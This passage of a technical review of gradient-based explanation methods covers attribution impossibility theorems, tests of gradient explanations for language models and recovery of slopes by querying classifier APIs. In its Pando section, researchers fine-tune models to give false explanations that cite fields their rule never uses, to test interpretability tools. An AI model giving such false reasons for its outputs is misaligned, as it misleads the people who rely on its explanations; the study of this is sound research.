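Three other architectures, tested at k = 20%, scored about −5, 2 and 1 points after standard training and about 15 points after adversarial training. In one adversarially trained network for SVHN, accuracy was roughly 40 points higher with the top 5% of pixels than with the bottom 5%. But adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

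The retrained networks may rely on different features from the original, so Shah and colleagues also built a data set in which the informative features are known. Each BlockMNIST image stacks two blocks in random order. One contains a digit, 0 or 1, that determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern that carries no information about the class. Standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet their gradients highlighted the pattern's block as well as the digit's. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

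Shah and colleagues call the cause feature leakage. The digit appears in the top block of some images and the bottom block of others, so a standard network has large gradients in both blocks. When they always put the digit at the top, the gradients of standard networks highlighted only the top block. They also proved that the gradients of a very wide network with one hidden layer, on a simplified version of the data, can be equally large in every block where a signal could appear.

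These slopes are correct. Suppose that a network computes x1 + x2 and that every input has a signal in only one of the two places, such as (1, 0). The gradient is (1, 1), which correctly predicts that adding a signal at x2 would raise the output. But it doesn't show which inputs produced the current output, since x2 contributed nothing. Gradient × Input does show this, because it gives (1, 0). Leakage is therefore a reason not to use the size of the gradient to find the important parts of an image, but it is not a reason to doubt the gradient's predictions for small changes.

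DiffROAR can't separate useful from useless pixels when every pixel carries the same information, because either half of the ranking is then enough to predict the label. It also takes a lot of computation, since one curve with 11 values of k, two masked data sets and five repeats requires up to 110 training runs. The tester needs the training data as well as the parameters.

### Impossibility theorems

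Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some questions, no test can certify the whole family of methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average output over several baselines). It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME do not.

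The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary over an interval around the input, and at least some of the baseline lies outside that interval. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

An example with one feature is enough to show how the proof works. The baseline is 0, the input is 2, and the user wants to know how the model behaves between 1 and 3. The table gives the outputs of three models, each of which is linear between the listed points.

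| Model | x = 0 (baseline) | x = 1 | x = 2 (input) | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Completeness forces the score to be f(2) − f(0), which is zero for all three models. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the output rises, falls or stays the same near the input. If all three models instead output −5 at the baseline, each would get a score of 5, even though their outputs between 1 and 3 would be unchanged. Any score is therefore compatible with any behaviour near the input. For several features, the proof adds up one such function per feature, and linearity ensures that each feature's score comes from its own function.

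Suppose that a user has to decide from the score which of two behaviours a model has, such as rising or falling. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all the models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest probability over all those with the second. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

which a user can also achieve by tossing a coin.

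The result covers two common uses of attributions: recourse, where an applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would help, and finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that might affect a diagnosis but should not. If income has a positive SHAP score, more income would not necessarily raise the applicant's score, and income may still affect that score even if its SHAP score is zero.

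Gradients are still exact within a linear region. At x = 2 the three models have gradients of 1, −1 and 0, which distinguish the models and predict their outputs exactly from x = 1 to x = 3. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because it is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues also state that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. But how small the changes must be depends on the model and, as Günther and colleagues' theorem implies, cannot be determined from the gradient alone.

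The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, and used attributions to predict the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image result is less surprising for gradients because a tenth of a pixel's range is about 19 times the smallest single-pixel change that typically took an image out of its linear region in the ordinary MNIST network of Lee and colleagues.

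The theorem does not show whether methods outside its conditions are reliable. For example, it does not apply to the method for language models described in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which is neither complete nor linear. Other limits may still apply to such methods. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated, because equally good models can rely on different features. If income and rent rise together, one accurate credit model may rely on income and another on rent, so faithful rankings for the two models would differ.

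Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output changes by at least 0.01 anywhere as one feature rises by up to 0.05, and knows that the slope never exceeds 1. If the output does change by 0.01 somewhere, it must differ from its original value over at least 0.01 of the feature's range, or a fifth of the total. Each randomly chosen value therefore has at least a 20% chance of revealing the change, and testing 11 values raises that minimum to about 91%. If the output never changes, the test never detects a change.

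The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a comparable effect more than 90% of the time. These runs take far more computation than a gradient but need only black-box access.

### Checks before relying on an explanation

The following sequence starts with the checks that take the least computation.

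1. Write down the claim that the explanation has to support, including the output, the features and the size of the change. "Debt matters" is too vague to test. "Paying off a tenth of this applicant's debt would raise the log-odds of approval by 0.45" is specific enough.
2. Check the calculation. Change one feature by a tiny amount, run the model again, and compare the result with the slope times the change. For Integrated Gradients, check completeness too. A mismatch usually means a programming error, too few points along the path, or numerical rounding.
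3. Make the change named in the claim and compare the actual effect with the predicted one. In a ReLU network, the prediction is exact if the activation pattern stays the same. Otherwise, try several sizes of change, using inputs that could really occur, and record where the error becomes too large.
4. Randomise the weights from the output layer down and compare the maps, keeping the signs and leaving out any multiplication by the input. If a map hardly changes, repeat the test on a task with a known answer before rejecting the method.
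5. If the claim is about which features matter most, run a deletion test against random rankings. Use at least two kinds of replacement and delete the same amount for every method. If the winner depends on the replacement, choose the replacement that matches the claim or don't use the test to pick a method.
6. If the training data are available, train a network of the same architecture on a task like BlockMNIST, where only one known part of the input determines the label. A method that also highlights other parts should not be used to locate the evidence for a prediction.
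7. If a decision about a person depends on the explanation, run the model on the specific alternatives open to that person and report those outputs alongside the attribution. For a refused applicant, these could be the scores after paying off a quarter, a half and all of the debt.

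## Gradient explanations of language models with open weights

A language model has open weights if its developer has published the parameters. Anyone with a suitable computer can then run backpropagation on it, as on any other network. A word can't change by a small amount as an applicant's income can, so a gradient explanation of text uses slopes with respect to the numbers the model converts the words into.

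### From words to slopes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding, a list of numbers, for each one. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic that software can differentiate. If the model has to answer yes or no, the natural output to differentiate is the log-odds of the two answers, which is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" at the point where the answer comes. One backward pass gives the slope of the log-odds with respect to every number in every embedding.

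Users want one score per word instead of thousands of slopes, and several methods can produce one. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, "used" is (1, 0) and "new" is (0, 1), and the slopes for the token "used" in a text about a used car are (3, −1).

- The length of the list of slopes is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2. It measures how strongly the log-odds respond to a small push in the most effective direction, and it is never negative.
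- Multiplying the slopes by the embedding and adding up gives 3, which is Gradient × Input.
- Multiplying the slopes by the difference between the two embeddings gives −4, the predicted change in the log-odds if "new" replaced "used".

Only the −4 predicts the effect of an edit someone could make to the text. But replacing a word changes the embedding by a large amount, so the prediction may be poor.

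To explain the effect of a whole field, such as the price of the car, users often add up the scores of its tokens. If the scores are vector lengths, fields with more tokens tend to get higher totals. A price with five tokens that each score 1 gets a total of 5 and outranks "used", even though each of those tokens scores lower than "used".

### Relevance patching

Gradients can be especially poor at predicting the effects of large changes inside a language model. Researchers use activation patching to find which internal parts produce an answer. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy one part's activations from the second run into the first, and record how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every part. Attribution patching estimates all the effects with one backward pass, by multiplying the gradient at each part by the difference between its activations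 in the two runs.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared attribution patching's estimates with the measured effects on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model must work out who received something. One prompt says that Tom and Anna went to a shop and that Tom gave a book to someone, and the other swaps the names. For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the estimates had almost no correlation with the measured effects (0.006). Relevance patching, or RelP, which keeps the single backward pass but changes its rules, reached 0.956. It also did better than attribution patching across the seven other models tested, though the gains for attention layers were smaller.

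Normalisation shows why the change helps. Language models repeatedly take a list of activations, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. The list (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (1, −1). With only two numbers, the result is (1, −1) whenever the first is larger, so all the slopes are zero. Changing (3, 1) to (1, 3) lowers the first result from 1 to −1, but the slopes predict no change. RelP holds the divisor fixed at 1, which turns the first result into (x1 − x2)/2, with slopes of ½ and −½. These correctly predict a fall of 2.

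The tradeoff is that RelP predicts the effects of small changes less accurately. If the 3 falls to 2, the first result stays at 1, as the true slopes predict, but RelP predicts a fall of 0.5. Swish, the smooth activation function from the section on exact explanations, behaves similarly. Holding its sigmoid factor fixed at its value for x = 1 gave a worse prediction for a small rise than the true slope did. But if x falls to zero, the output falls by 0.731, exactly as the fixed factor predicts.

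| Part of the model | Ordinary backward pass | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Includes the input's effect on the divisor | Holds the divisor fixed |
| Smooth activation function | Uses the true slope | Holds the nonlinear factor fixed |
| Attention, which mixes information between tokens | Includes the input's effect on the mixing weights | Holds the mixing weights fixed |
| Gate, which multiplies two activations | Gives each factor its full slope | Gives each factor half its slope |
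| Linear layer | Multiplies by the weights | Does the same, or uses a variant that reduces noise |

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) introduced the rules for normalisation and attention because Gradient × Input scores stop adding up to the output at those two steps. The rule for gates halves the gradients for a similar reason. For the product 2 × 3 = 6, Gradient × Input assigns 6 to each factor, or 12 in total, and halving the gradients brings the total back to 6.

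Halving makes the scores depend on how a programmer wrote the model. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4. The numbers get scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4). In both cases, setting any one of the numbers to zero removes the whole 24. The paper's results also support RelP's choice to hold the attention weights fixed. In the language model BERT, this gave scores that agreed better with leave-one-out ablation (removing one token and recording the change) than a rule that also passes scores back through those weights. The benefit was greatest in the middle and late layers.

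RelP scores are therefore not gradients, and queries alone can't recover them. Someone also has to choose suitable rules for each kind of model.

### Pando

Testing whether any of these scores help a person predict what a model will do requires models whose real rules are known. For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built 720 such models by fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with about two billion parameters. Each model answers yes or no about a car to buy, a film to watch or a possible policy violation, described by ten fields such as price, colour and condition. Its answers follow a randomly generated decision tree. A tree of depth one checks a single field, such as "yes if the car is used", and a tree of depth four checks four. The researchers trained 20 models for every combination of depth, topic and explanation condition, and kept only those that followed their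 rule on more than 95% of test inputs.

Unlike most tests of interpretability, Pando varies whether models explain their answers and whether those explanations are true. Some models learned only to answer, others to add a truthful reason, and the rest to add a false one that cited fields their rule never uses. Zhong and colleagues wanted to avoid crediting a white-box tool with information that anyone could get by asking the model. They prove that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information that its output adds about the answer to be predicted, beyond what the model's replies and stated reason already provide.

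For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The gradient tool computed the norm of each token's gradient for the yes-or-no log-odds and summed these norms within each field. The RelP tool did the same with the changed backward rules and did not copy activations between prompts. A third option started the model's reply with its answer and "because" and let the model finish the sentence.

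The table gives the percentage of correct predictions and, in brackets, the F1 score for naming the right fields. The F1 score combines the share of named fields that were right with the share of right fields that were named.

| Added to the ten replies | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP scores | 79.7 (78.4) | 79.4 (75.7) | 78.7 (75.6) |
| Gradient scores | 77.9 (73.6) | 75.8 (71.4) | 77.6 (73.7) |
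| The model's stated reason | 76.4 (65.7) | 81.8 (80.5) | 73.1 (56.2) |
| Nothing | 75.0 (61.6) | 73.0 (60.1) | 75.0 (64.2) |

When the model's stated reasons were true, asking for them worked best. When they were false, asking was worse than using the ten replies alone, but gradients and RelP still helped. None of the other white-box tools beat the replies alone by more than half a percentage point. These tools included the logit lens, which treats the model's intermediate activations as if they were its final ones, and sparse autoencoders, which split activations into thousands of features intended to be easier to interpret.

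The gains in accuracy are small, and the plain gradient's 90% confidence interval overlaps with that of the replies alone. The gains in naming fields are much clearer. But knowing the fields isn't enough to know the rule, because the tree also has a threshold or value at every branching point, and a tree of depth four has 15 branching points. The results for models without explanations show the effect of depth.

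| Added to the ten replies | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP scores | 96.6 (98.6) | 90.4 (90.2) | 70.9 (67.9) | 60.8 (56.7) |
| Gradient scores | 96.6 (97.5) | 87.7 (83.7) | 68.5 (64.9) | 58.6 (48.3) |
| Nothing | 94.4 (92.5) | 83.9 (75.5) | 64.5 (44.5) | 57.2 (34.0) |

At depth four, all the methods using a language model scored between about 57% and 61%. Copying the answer from the most similar of the ten inputs scored 59.0%, so even a fairly good idea of the right fields helped little with prediction.

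### What the scores respond to

Zhong and colleagues also asked why the gradient methods worked when the others did not. They took the scores of the five two-valued fields, such as colour and condition, in 80 car-buying models, and measured how much of the variation was explained by the field's identity, its value, and whether the rule used it. For gradient scores, the field's identity explained 5% of the variation, its value another 2%, and whether the rule used it a further 19%. For RelP the figures were 3%, 2% and 56%. For the logit lens they were 47%, 0.2% and 2%, so its scores mostly reflected which field was being scored.

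A second measure, covering all ten fields, was the estimated chance that a field scores higher in a model that uses it than in a model that does not. Guessing gives 0.50. The average was 0.90 for RelP, 0.85 for gradients, and about 0.50 for every version of the sparse autoencoder tool.

Both results are more favourable than a user with one model would see, because the calculation of explained variation left out numeric fields and the second measure compares each field only with itself. The plain gradient is clearly biased when different fields are compared. Price averaged 45.6 in models that did not use it, while colour averaged only 25.8 in models that relied on it. Ranking fields by raw gradient score could therefore put an irrelevant price above a decisive colour. One likely reason is that numbers often take up more tokens. RelP's averages were in the right order, at 7.3 for an irrelevant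 price and 10.0 for a relevant colour, but the margin could be small. In a model that answered yes for used cars and no for new ones, one car's condition scored 7.9 and its price 6.8.

Pando's results also depend on its limit of ten random queries. A simple program with no access to the weights generated 200,000 decision trees and predicted answers by a vote among those that fitted the ten replies. It was correct on 77.1% of answers for models without explanations, 76.3% for those with truthful explanations and 78.5% for those with false ones, about as well as GPT-5.1 with gradients. The program had the advantage of knowing that the rules were trees, but it was worse at naming the fields. To establish which fields each model used, Zhong and colleagues changed one field at a time, 10,000 times each, and checked whether the answer changed. This method needs only black-box access, and anyone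 who holds the weights can run as many such checks as they like. Pando therefore shows how much information ten gradients contain, but not that gradients are the best use of open weights.

The researchers also had an AI agent try to improve the method. In about 25 hours it tried 78 variants and gained one or two points of accuracy over RelP, mostly by improving prompts and generating candidate rules. It found no new source of information. It remains open whether any of this carries over to a large model with a rule that nobody planted, and to text without labelled fields.

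### Ordinary text and the choice of deletion

The evidence is less favourable for ordinary text. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested gradients and attention weights on seven language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and four English tasks: two on film reviews, one on news topics and one on whether one sentence follows from another. The test keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, alters the rest, and measures how much of the original prediction remains. It then repeats this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random selections that the explanation beats, so a useless explanation scores about 50%.

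The scores depend heavily on how the other words are altered. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the other words gives 0.72, so the explanation preserves (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal, and it wins 92% of the comparisons. Filling the gaps with words from other reviews instead gives 0.61, which lowers the preserved signal to 39% and the win rate to 68%.

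The largest difference in the study was 44 percentage points, for attention weights with Llama 3.2 on the sentence task, where the result fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement words. For gradients, the same model and task gave 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with replacement words.

With deletion, half of the gradient results had win rates below 50%. They made up 14 of the 18 such results among the 56 combinations of model, task and method. In the low-scoring cases, the largest slopes belonged to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. Basu and Chakraborty call every result below 50% "anti-faithful", which is too strong for one model's 49.6% on news topics, but several gradient results were near 42%. The best gradient result was 97.2%, for Llama 3.1 on the sentence task.

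Even the wording of the prompt can reverse the result. On the sentence task, gradients for GPT-2 had a win rate of 14.7% with one prompt and 68.6% with another. With either prompt, GPT-2 answered only about a third of the examples correctly, no better than guessing among three answers, so there may have been little reasoning for an explanation to capture.

Gradients look unreliable in ICE and useful in Pando, but the results are compatible because the two papers test gradients differently. Pando adds up scores within labelled fields and averages them over ten inputs, so a large gradient on "a" or "with" never enters the comparison. ICE works on single texts and treats those words like any others. It also alters four fifths of the text, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a small change. Explaining structured text, such as a loan application with named fields, is closer to Pando's setting,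 while someone highlighting words in a customer's letter should expect results more like those of ICE.

### Attributions to internal features

An attribution can also score a model's internal features instead of its input tokens. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests this on GPT-2 Small, using a sparse autoencoder that splits one layer's activations into 32,768 features. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict from these features whether a film review is positive. They explained the probe with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of Gradient × Input that multiplies the gradient by the distance from a baseline.

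To test the explanations, they increased one feature at a time inside the language model and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". They then computed the rank correlation between the scores and these changes across 116 features. When signs were ignored, the correlation was 0.26 for a linear probe, for which the three methods are identical, and 0.28 for SHAP and Integrated Gradients on a probe with a hidden layer. The scores thus gave a modest indication of which features mattered. With signs included, the correlations were between −0.16 and −0.03, none distinguishable from zero, so the scores did not indicate whether a feature raised or lowered the logit difference.

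This finding is weaker evidence about gradients than it seems. The linear probe's weights are its gradient, and they predicted the direction of the effect better than any other score, with a correlation of 0.41. The other methods multiply each weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average over 100 sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed then averaged these products over 2,000 more sentences from the same collection. The expected average difference is zero, so its sign depends mostly on which sentences the researchers drew. Scores for individual sentences avoid this averaging. When the researchers removed active features one at a time, these scores correlated positively but weakly with the direction of the effect, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other.

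Another problem is that the attributions explain the probe, but the effects are measured on the language model, which may ignore information that the probe uses. Madsen and colleagues similarly point out that even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that the information is present. In Pando, by contrast, the gradient and the test concern the same yes-or-no answer from the same model.

An attribution for a text is a poor way to find out what the text is missing. When the researchers appended a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, the attribution scores identified the features whose activation had changed, with a success rate of 0.79 on a measure where guessing gives 0.50. When they deleted the one opinionated word from a sentence, the rate was 0.52.

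### Slopes and missing words

Madsen and colleagues objected in August 2026 that slopes describe changes too small to interest anyone. This objection is strongest for text. A person who asks what "gorgeous" contributed to a prediction imagines the review without it, or with "dull" in its place. The first section's reply, that some applicants do want to know about a small change in their debts, doesn't carry over to text, because no word is a tiny distance from "gorgeous".

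Their alternative is to train a model on texts with some tokens masked, so that masked tokens are a normal input. A token's attribution is then how much the logit falls when that token is masked. This measures the effect directly, but it requires a model trained this way, such as the one their company has built, and a separate run for each token instead of one backward pass. They argue that gradients fail but don't measure how badly.

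Pando's results limit this argument. Its models were not trained to respond linearly to changes in their embeddings, yet the slopes still tended to be larger for the fields that determined the answer. But GPT-5.1 used the scores only as hints about which fields mattered. Pando did not test whether a score predicts how much the log-odds change when "new" replaces "used", which is the kind of agreement that Madsen and colleagues require. Both papers can be right, and a user with open weights can check the prediction for any particular word by replacing it and running the model again.

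### Answers longer than one token

All the explanations above concern a single output token, such as "yes". Language models usually write more than one token, and later words depend on earlier ones. Suppose a lender's model reads an application, writes that the applicant has 200 left each month after rent, and then writes "refuse". That "refuse" may depend mostly on the "200" that the model wrote.

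The common approach is to explain each generated token separately, keep only the scores for the prompt, and add them up. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that this ignores how generated tokens influence one another. If "refuse" gets 0.9 of its score from the generated token "200" and 0.1 from a missed payment in the prompt, an explanation of "refuse" would include only the missed payment.

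Their method, CAGE, passes the scores back through the generated tokens. If "200" gets half its score from the income and half from the rent, then each of those receives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of the score for "refuse", and the missed payment keeps its 0.1. For longer answers, put the share that each token draws from each earlier one in a matrix A. The total influence along all routes is then

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

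where I is the identity matrix. CAGE works with gradients or any other method that scores single tokens. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and tasks that need several steps of reasoning, it improved average faithfulness scores by up to 40%.

CAGE sets negative scores to zero so that the shares add up to 1. If the applicant's long employment record had counted against refusal, the explanation would leave it out. Walker and Ewetz accept this because negative scores can cancel or grow unstable as they pass through many tokens. But a refused applicant would also want to see the evidence in their favour.

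## Recovering the gradient by querying an API

A user who can send numbers to a classifier and read the probabilities it returns can often work out the classifier's slopes. For the linear credit model in the first section, three queries and some subtraction were enough. A nonlinear model's slopes change from one input to another, so the user also has to decide how far to move each feature and check that the estimated slopes describe the model near the input.

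### Choosing the step

The simplest method changes one feature at a time. Let L(x) be the log-odds of two classes at the input x, calculated from the returned probabilities. If h is the size of the change and eᵢ is one unit of feature i, then

slope of feature i ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)] / h.

This estimate is called a finite difference. For d features it takes d + 1 queries, the minimum from the earlier counting argument.

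The two-unit ReLU network from the second section shows how too large a step gives the wrong slope. We treat its score as the log-odds of approval against refusal. At (1, 1), the score is 3.5 and the gradient is (3, 3). A step of 0.1 in x1 from there gives the correct slope of 3, but a step of 2 gives a slope of 2 because it crosses into a region where the slope is 1.

Even in a smooth model, a long step averages over changing slopes. *MAFT* (2024), which uses finite differences to look for unfair treatment in black-box models, shows that the resulting error is proportional to the step size h. For the score x1² + x2² at (2, 3), a step of 0.001 gives slopes of 4.001 and 6.001 instead of 4 and 6. Stepping in both directions and dividing the difference by 2h removes the largest part of the error, but takes 2d queries for d features. In this example, it removes all of the error.

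A shorter step reduces these errors but magnifies the effect of rounding. Suppose the API rounds probabilities to two decimals. At (1, 1) the probability of approval is 0.9707, which the API returns as 0.97. The table shows what the user would conclude about x1, whose true slope is 3.

| Change in x1 | True probability | Returned probability | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | 0.9715 | 0.97 | 0 |
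| +0.1 | 0.9781 | 0.98 | 4.16 |
| +0.9 | 0.9980 | 1.00 | Undefined |
| −0.9 | 0.6900 | 0.69 | 2.97 |

Lowering x1 by 0.9 works best because it moves the probability towards one half, where rounding changes the log-odds least. When a classifier is very confident, it therefore helps to step in the direction that lowers its confidence. But the step of 0.9 only just stays in the region, because h1 switches off at x1 = 0, and an API user can't see where this happens.

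For a smooth model, the user can balance the two errors. If rounding shifts each log-odds value by at most δ, and the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the slope is wrong by at most

βh/2 + 2δ/h.

This bound is smallest at h = 2√(δ/β), where it equals 2√(βδ). If β = 1 and the API rounds probabilities to four decimals, δ is about 0.0002 for probabilities near one half. The best step and the error bound are then both about 0.03. At a probability of 0.999, δ is about 0.05, and the error bound is 0.45 even at the best step.

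Even if an API doesn't round its replies, a change to the input can be too small to have any effect. Many neural networks calculate with 32-bit numbers, and in that arithmetic adding 0.00000001 to a pixel value of 0.5 gives 0.5 again.

Models made of decision trees need more caution, because their output is constant between the thresholds at which the trees branch, so the true slope is zero almost everywhere. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) nevertheless applies finite differences with a step of 0.01 to XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many trees, to explain which parts of a circuit look malicious. With five features, this takes five extra evaluations and 0.16 milliseconds, compared with 1.10 milliseconds for SHAP. But each result is either zero or a jump divided by 0.01. If the probability jumps by 0.2 within the step, the reported slope is 20. A step of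 0.001 that crossed the same threshold would give 200, so the result depends on the step as well as the model.

### OpenAPI

An input can lie arbitrarily close to the edge of its linear region, so any fixed step can cross that edge for some inputs. OpenAPI, the method of Cong and colleagues, adjusts the step for each input and tests the result before accepting it.

1. Query the input and choose a box centred on it. Cong and colleagues started with sides of length 1, for pixel values from 0 to 1.
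2. Draw d + 1 points at random from the box and query them.
3. To explain class c against class c′, turn each reply into the log-odds equation from the counting argument, D·x + B = ln(y_c / y_c′). Together with the input, this gives d + 2 equations in d + 1 unknowns.
4. Look for values of D and B that satisfy all d + 2 equations. Do this for every other class, using the same replies. If every set of equations has a solution, accept the slopes and average them over the other classes to get the decision features of c.
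5. If any set has no solution, halve the sides of the box and return to step 2 with new points.

The two-unit network has two features, so each round needs three new points and produces four equations. A real run would draw the points at random, but round numbers are easier to follow. Suppose they are (1.1, 1), (1, 1.1) and (0.9, 1.05). With the input (1, 1), the equations are

D1 + D2 + B = 3.5

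1.1·D1 + D2 + B = 3.8

D1 + 1.1·D2 + B = 3.8

0.9·D1 + 1.05·D2 + B = 3.35.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives D1 = 3, and subtracting it from the third gives D2 = 3. The constant B is then −2.5. These values predict 2.7 + 3.15 − 2.5 = 3.35 for the last point, which matches the reply, so OpenAPI accepts (3, 3).

If (1.1, 1) is replaced with (3, 1), which lies in another region and has a score of 7.5, the first three equations still have a solution, with slopes (2, 3) and a constant of −1.5. The error shows up only at (0.9, 1.05), where this solution predicts 3.45 but the API returns 3.35. Because the equations contradict each other, OpenAPI halves the box and tries again.

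### Why one extra equation is enough

With only d + 1 randomly placed points, the equations almost always have exactly one solution, whether or not the points share a region. A user who stopped there would get no warning when the slopes were wrong. Cong and colleagues call this approach the naive method and prove that if even one point has a different formula from the input, then with probability 1 the solution is wrong for at least one pair of classes.

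The extra equation exposes the error unless the wrong formula happens to satisfy it. In the example, the wrong formula is 2·x1 + 3·x2 − 1.5, while the true formula at (0.9, 1.05) is 3·x1 + 3·x2 − 2.5. The two agree only where x1 = 1, and a point drawn at random from a box has probability zero of landing on that line.

The general proof leaves out one sampled point's equation at a time. The other d + 1 equations determine a formula that doesn't depend on that point. If the formula for the point's own region has different slopes, the two formulas agree only on a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the box, and a random point lands there with probability 0. If the slopes are the same but the constants differ, the formulas agree nowhere. So if all d + 2 equations are consistent, every sampled point has the same formula with probability 1.

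The input itself isn't drawn from the box, so Cong and colleagues assume that inputs come from a continuous distribution. This assumption also rules out an input exactly on an edge, where no box would be small enough.

The proof also assumes exact replies, so it doesn't hold when the API rounds. If the API rounds to two decimals, its replies at the four points (1, 1), (1.1, 1), (1, 1.1) and (0.9, 1.05) are 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97. The first three give slopes of (4.16, 4.16) and predict a log-odds of 3.27 at the last point, but the reply there corresponds to 3.48. OpenAPI would reject this box even though all four points share a region. It would keep halving the box until every point was within about 0.025 of the input in each feature. All the replies would then be 0.97, so slopes of zero would satisfy all the equations and OpenAPI would accept them.

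Anyone using the method on a real service should therefore reject a solution unless the replies differ by many times the rounding unit. Because the replies are rounded, the test must also allow small mismatches. Accepting a solution then means only that the model is close to linear across the sampled points, which is useful but weaker than the theorem's conclusion.

### Tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

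Cong and colleagues tested OpenAPI on two models, using 1,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which have 784 pixels per image. One model was a ReLU network with three hidden layers. The other was a logistic model tree, which sorts inputs with a decision tree and applies a separate linear classifier in each leaf. They had the parameters of both models, so they could compare the recovered slopes with the correct ones.

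For the neural network, OpenAPI needed an average of 10.3 rounds on Fashion-MNIST and 10.8 on MNIST. Each round takes 785 new queries, so one explanation took roughly 8,100 to 8,500 queries on average, more than ten times the minimum. For the logistic model trees, it needed an average of 6.0 and 8.6 rounds, respectively. Every search took fewer than 20 rounds.

Most of these queries go to boxes that are too large. A user could reject many of these boxes with far fewer queries by testing a few straight lines through the input. Within one region, the log-odds at the input must equal the average of the log-odds at two points at equal distances on opposite sides of it, so a mismatch shows that the box is too large. The user would still need the full set of equations at the end, because a box that is too large can also pass this test.

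The alternatives were ZOO and LIME, each with a fixed distance of 0.01, 0.0001 or 0.00000001. ZOO comes from research on fooling classifiers and steps in both directions along each feature, which takes 1,568 queries here. Cong and colleagues applied both methods to the log-odds, and fitted LIME's linear model by ordinary regression and by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients.

OpenAPI's slopes were the closest to the correct ones on every model and data set. The errors of ZOO and of LIME with ordinary regression grew once the distance passed a critical value, which differed between models and images. They also grew at the smallest distance, where the replies differed too little for computer arithmetic to calculate the slopes accurately.

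LIME with ridge regression did badly throughout because its penalty outweighed the data and shrank the estimated slopes almost to zero. For example, if the true slope is 3 and 1,000 points lie 0.0001 to either side of the input, a penalty weight of 1 gives an estimated slope of about 0.00003, so the fitted model predicts nearly the same output everywhere.

At a distance of 0.0001, ZOO's points left the input's region for only 0.5% of the Fashion-MNIST images and 1% of the MNIST images when the model was the neural network, and for none when it was a logistic model tree. ZOO used about a fifth of OpenAPI's queries, but it had no way to identify the exceptions. One more query, for the input itself, would reveal most of them, because the slopes measured in the two directions should be equal when the points share a region. OpenAPI's advantage is strongest when a user needs assurance about one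 particular prediction and has no parameters to check against.

Cong and colleagues also changed up to 200 pixels in order of importance and recorded the effect on the prediction. OpenAPI usually did better than the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, although all three had access to the parameters. OpenBox would calculate the same decision features directly from the parameters, so the result favours decision features over the outputs and scores that the other methods used, rather than queries over parameters. The plain gradient was at a particular disadvantage because the researchers discarded its signs, even though the test treated positive and negative pixels differently.

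### Estimating slopes from random noise

OpenAPI becomes impractical for large images. For a colour image with 268,203 values, ten rounds would take about 2.7 million queries, or about three days at ten queries a second. Storing the coefficients of one set of equations would take more than 500 gigabytes.

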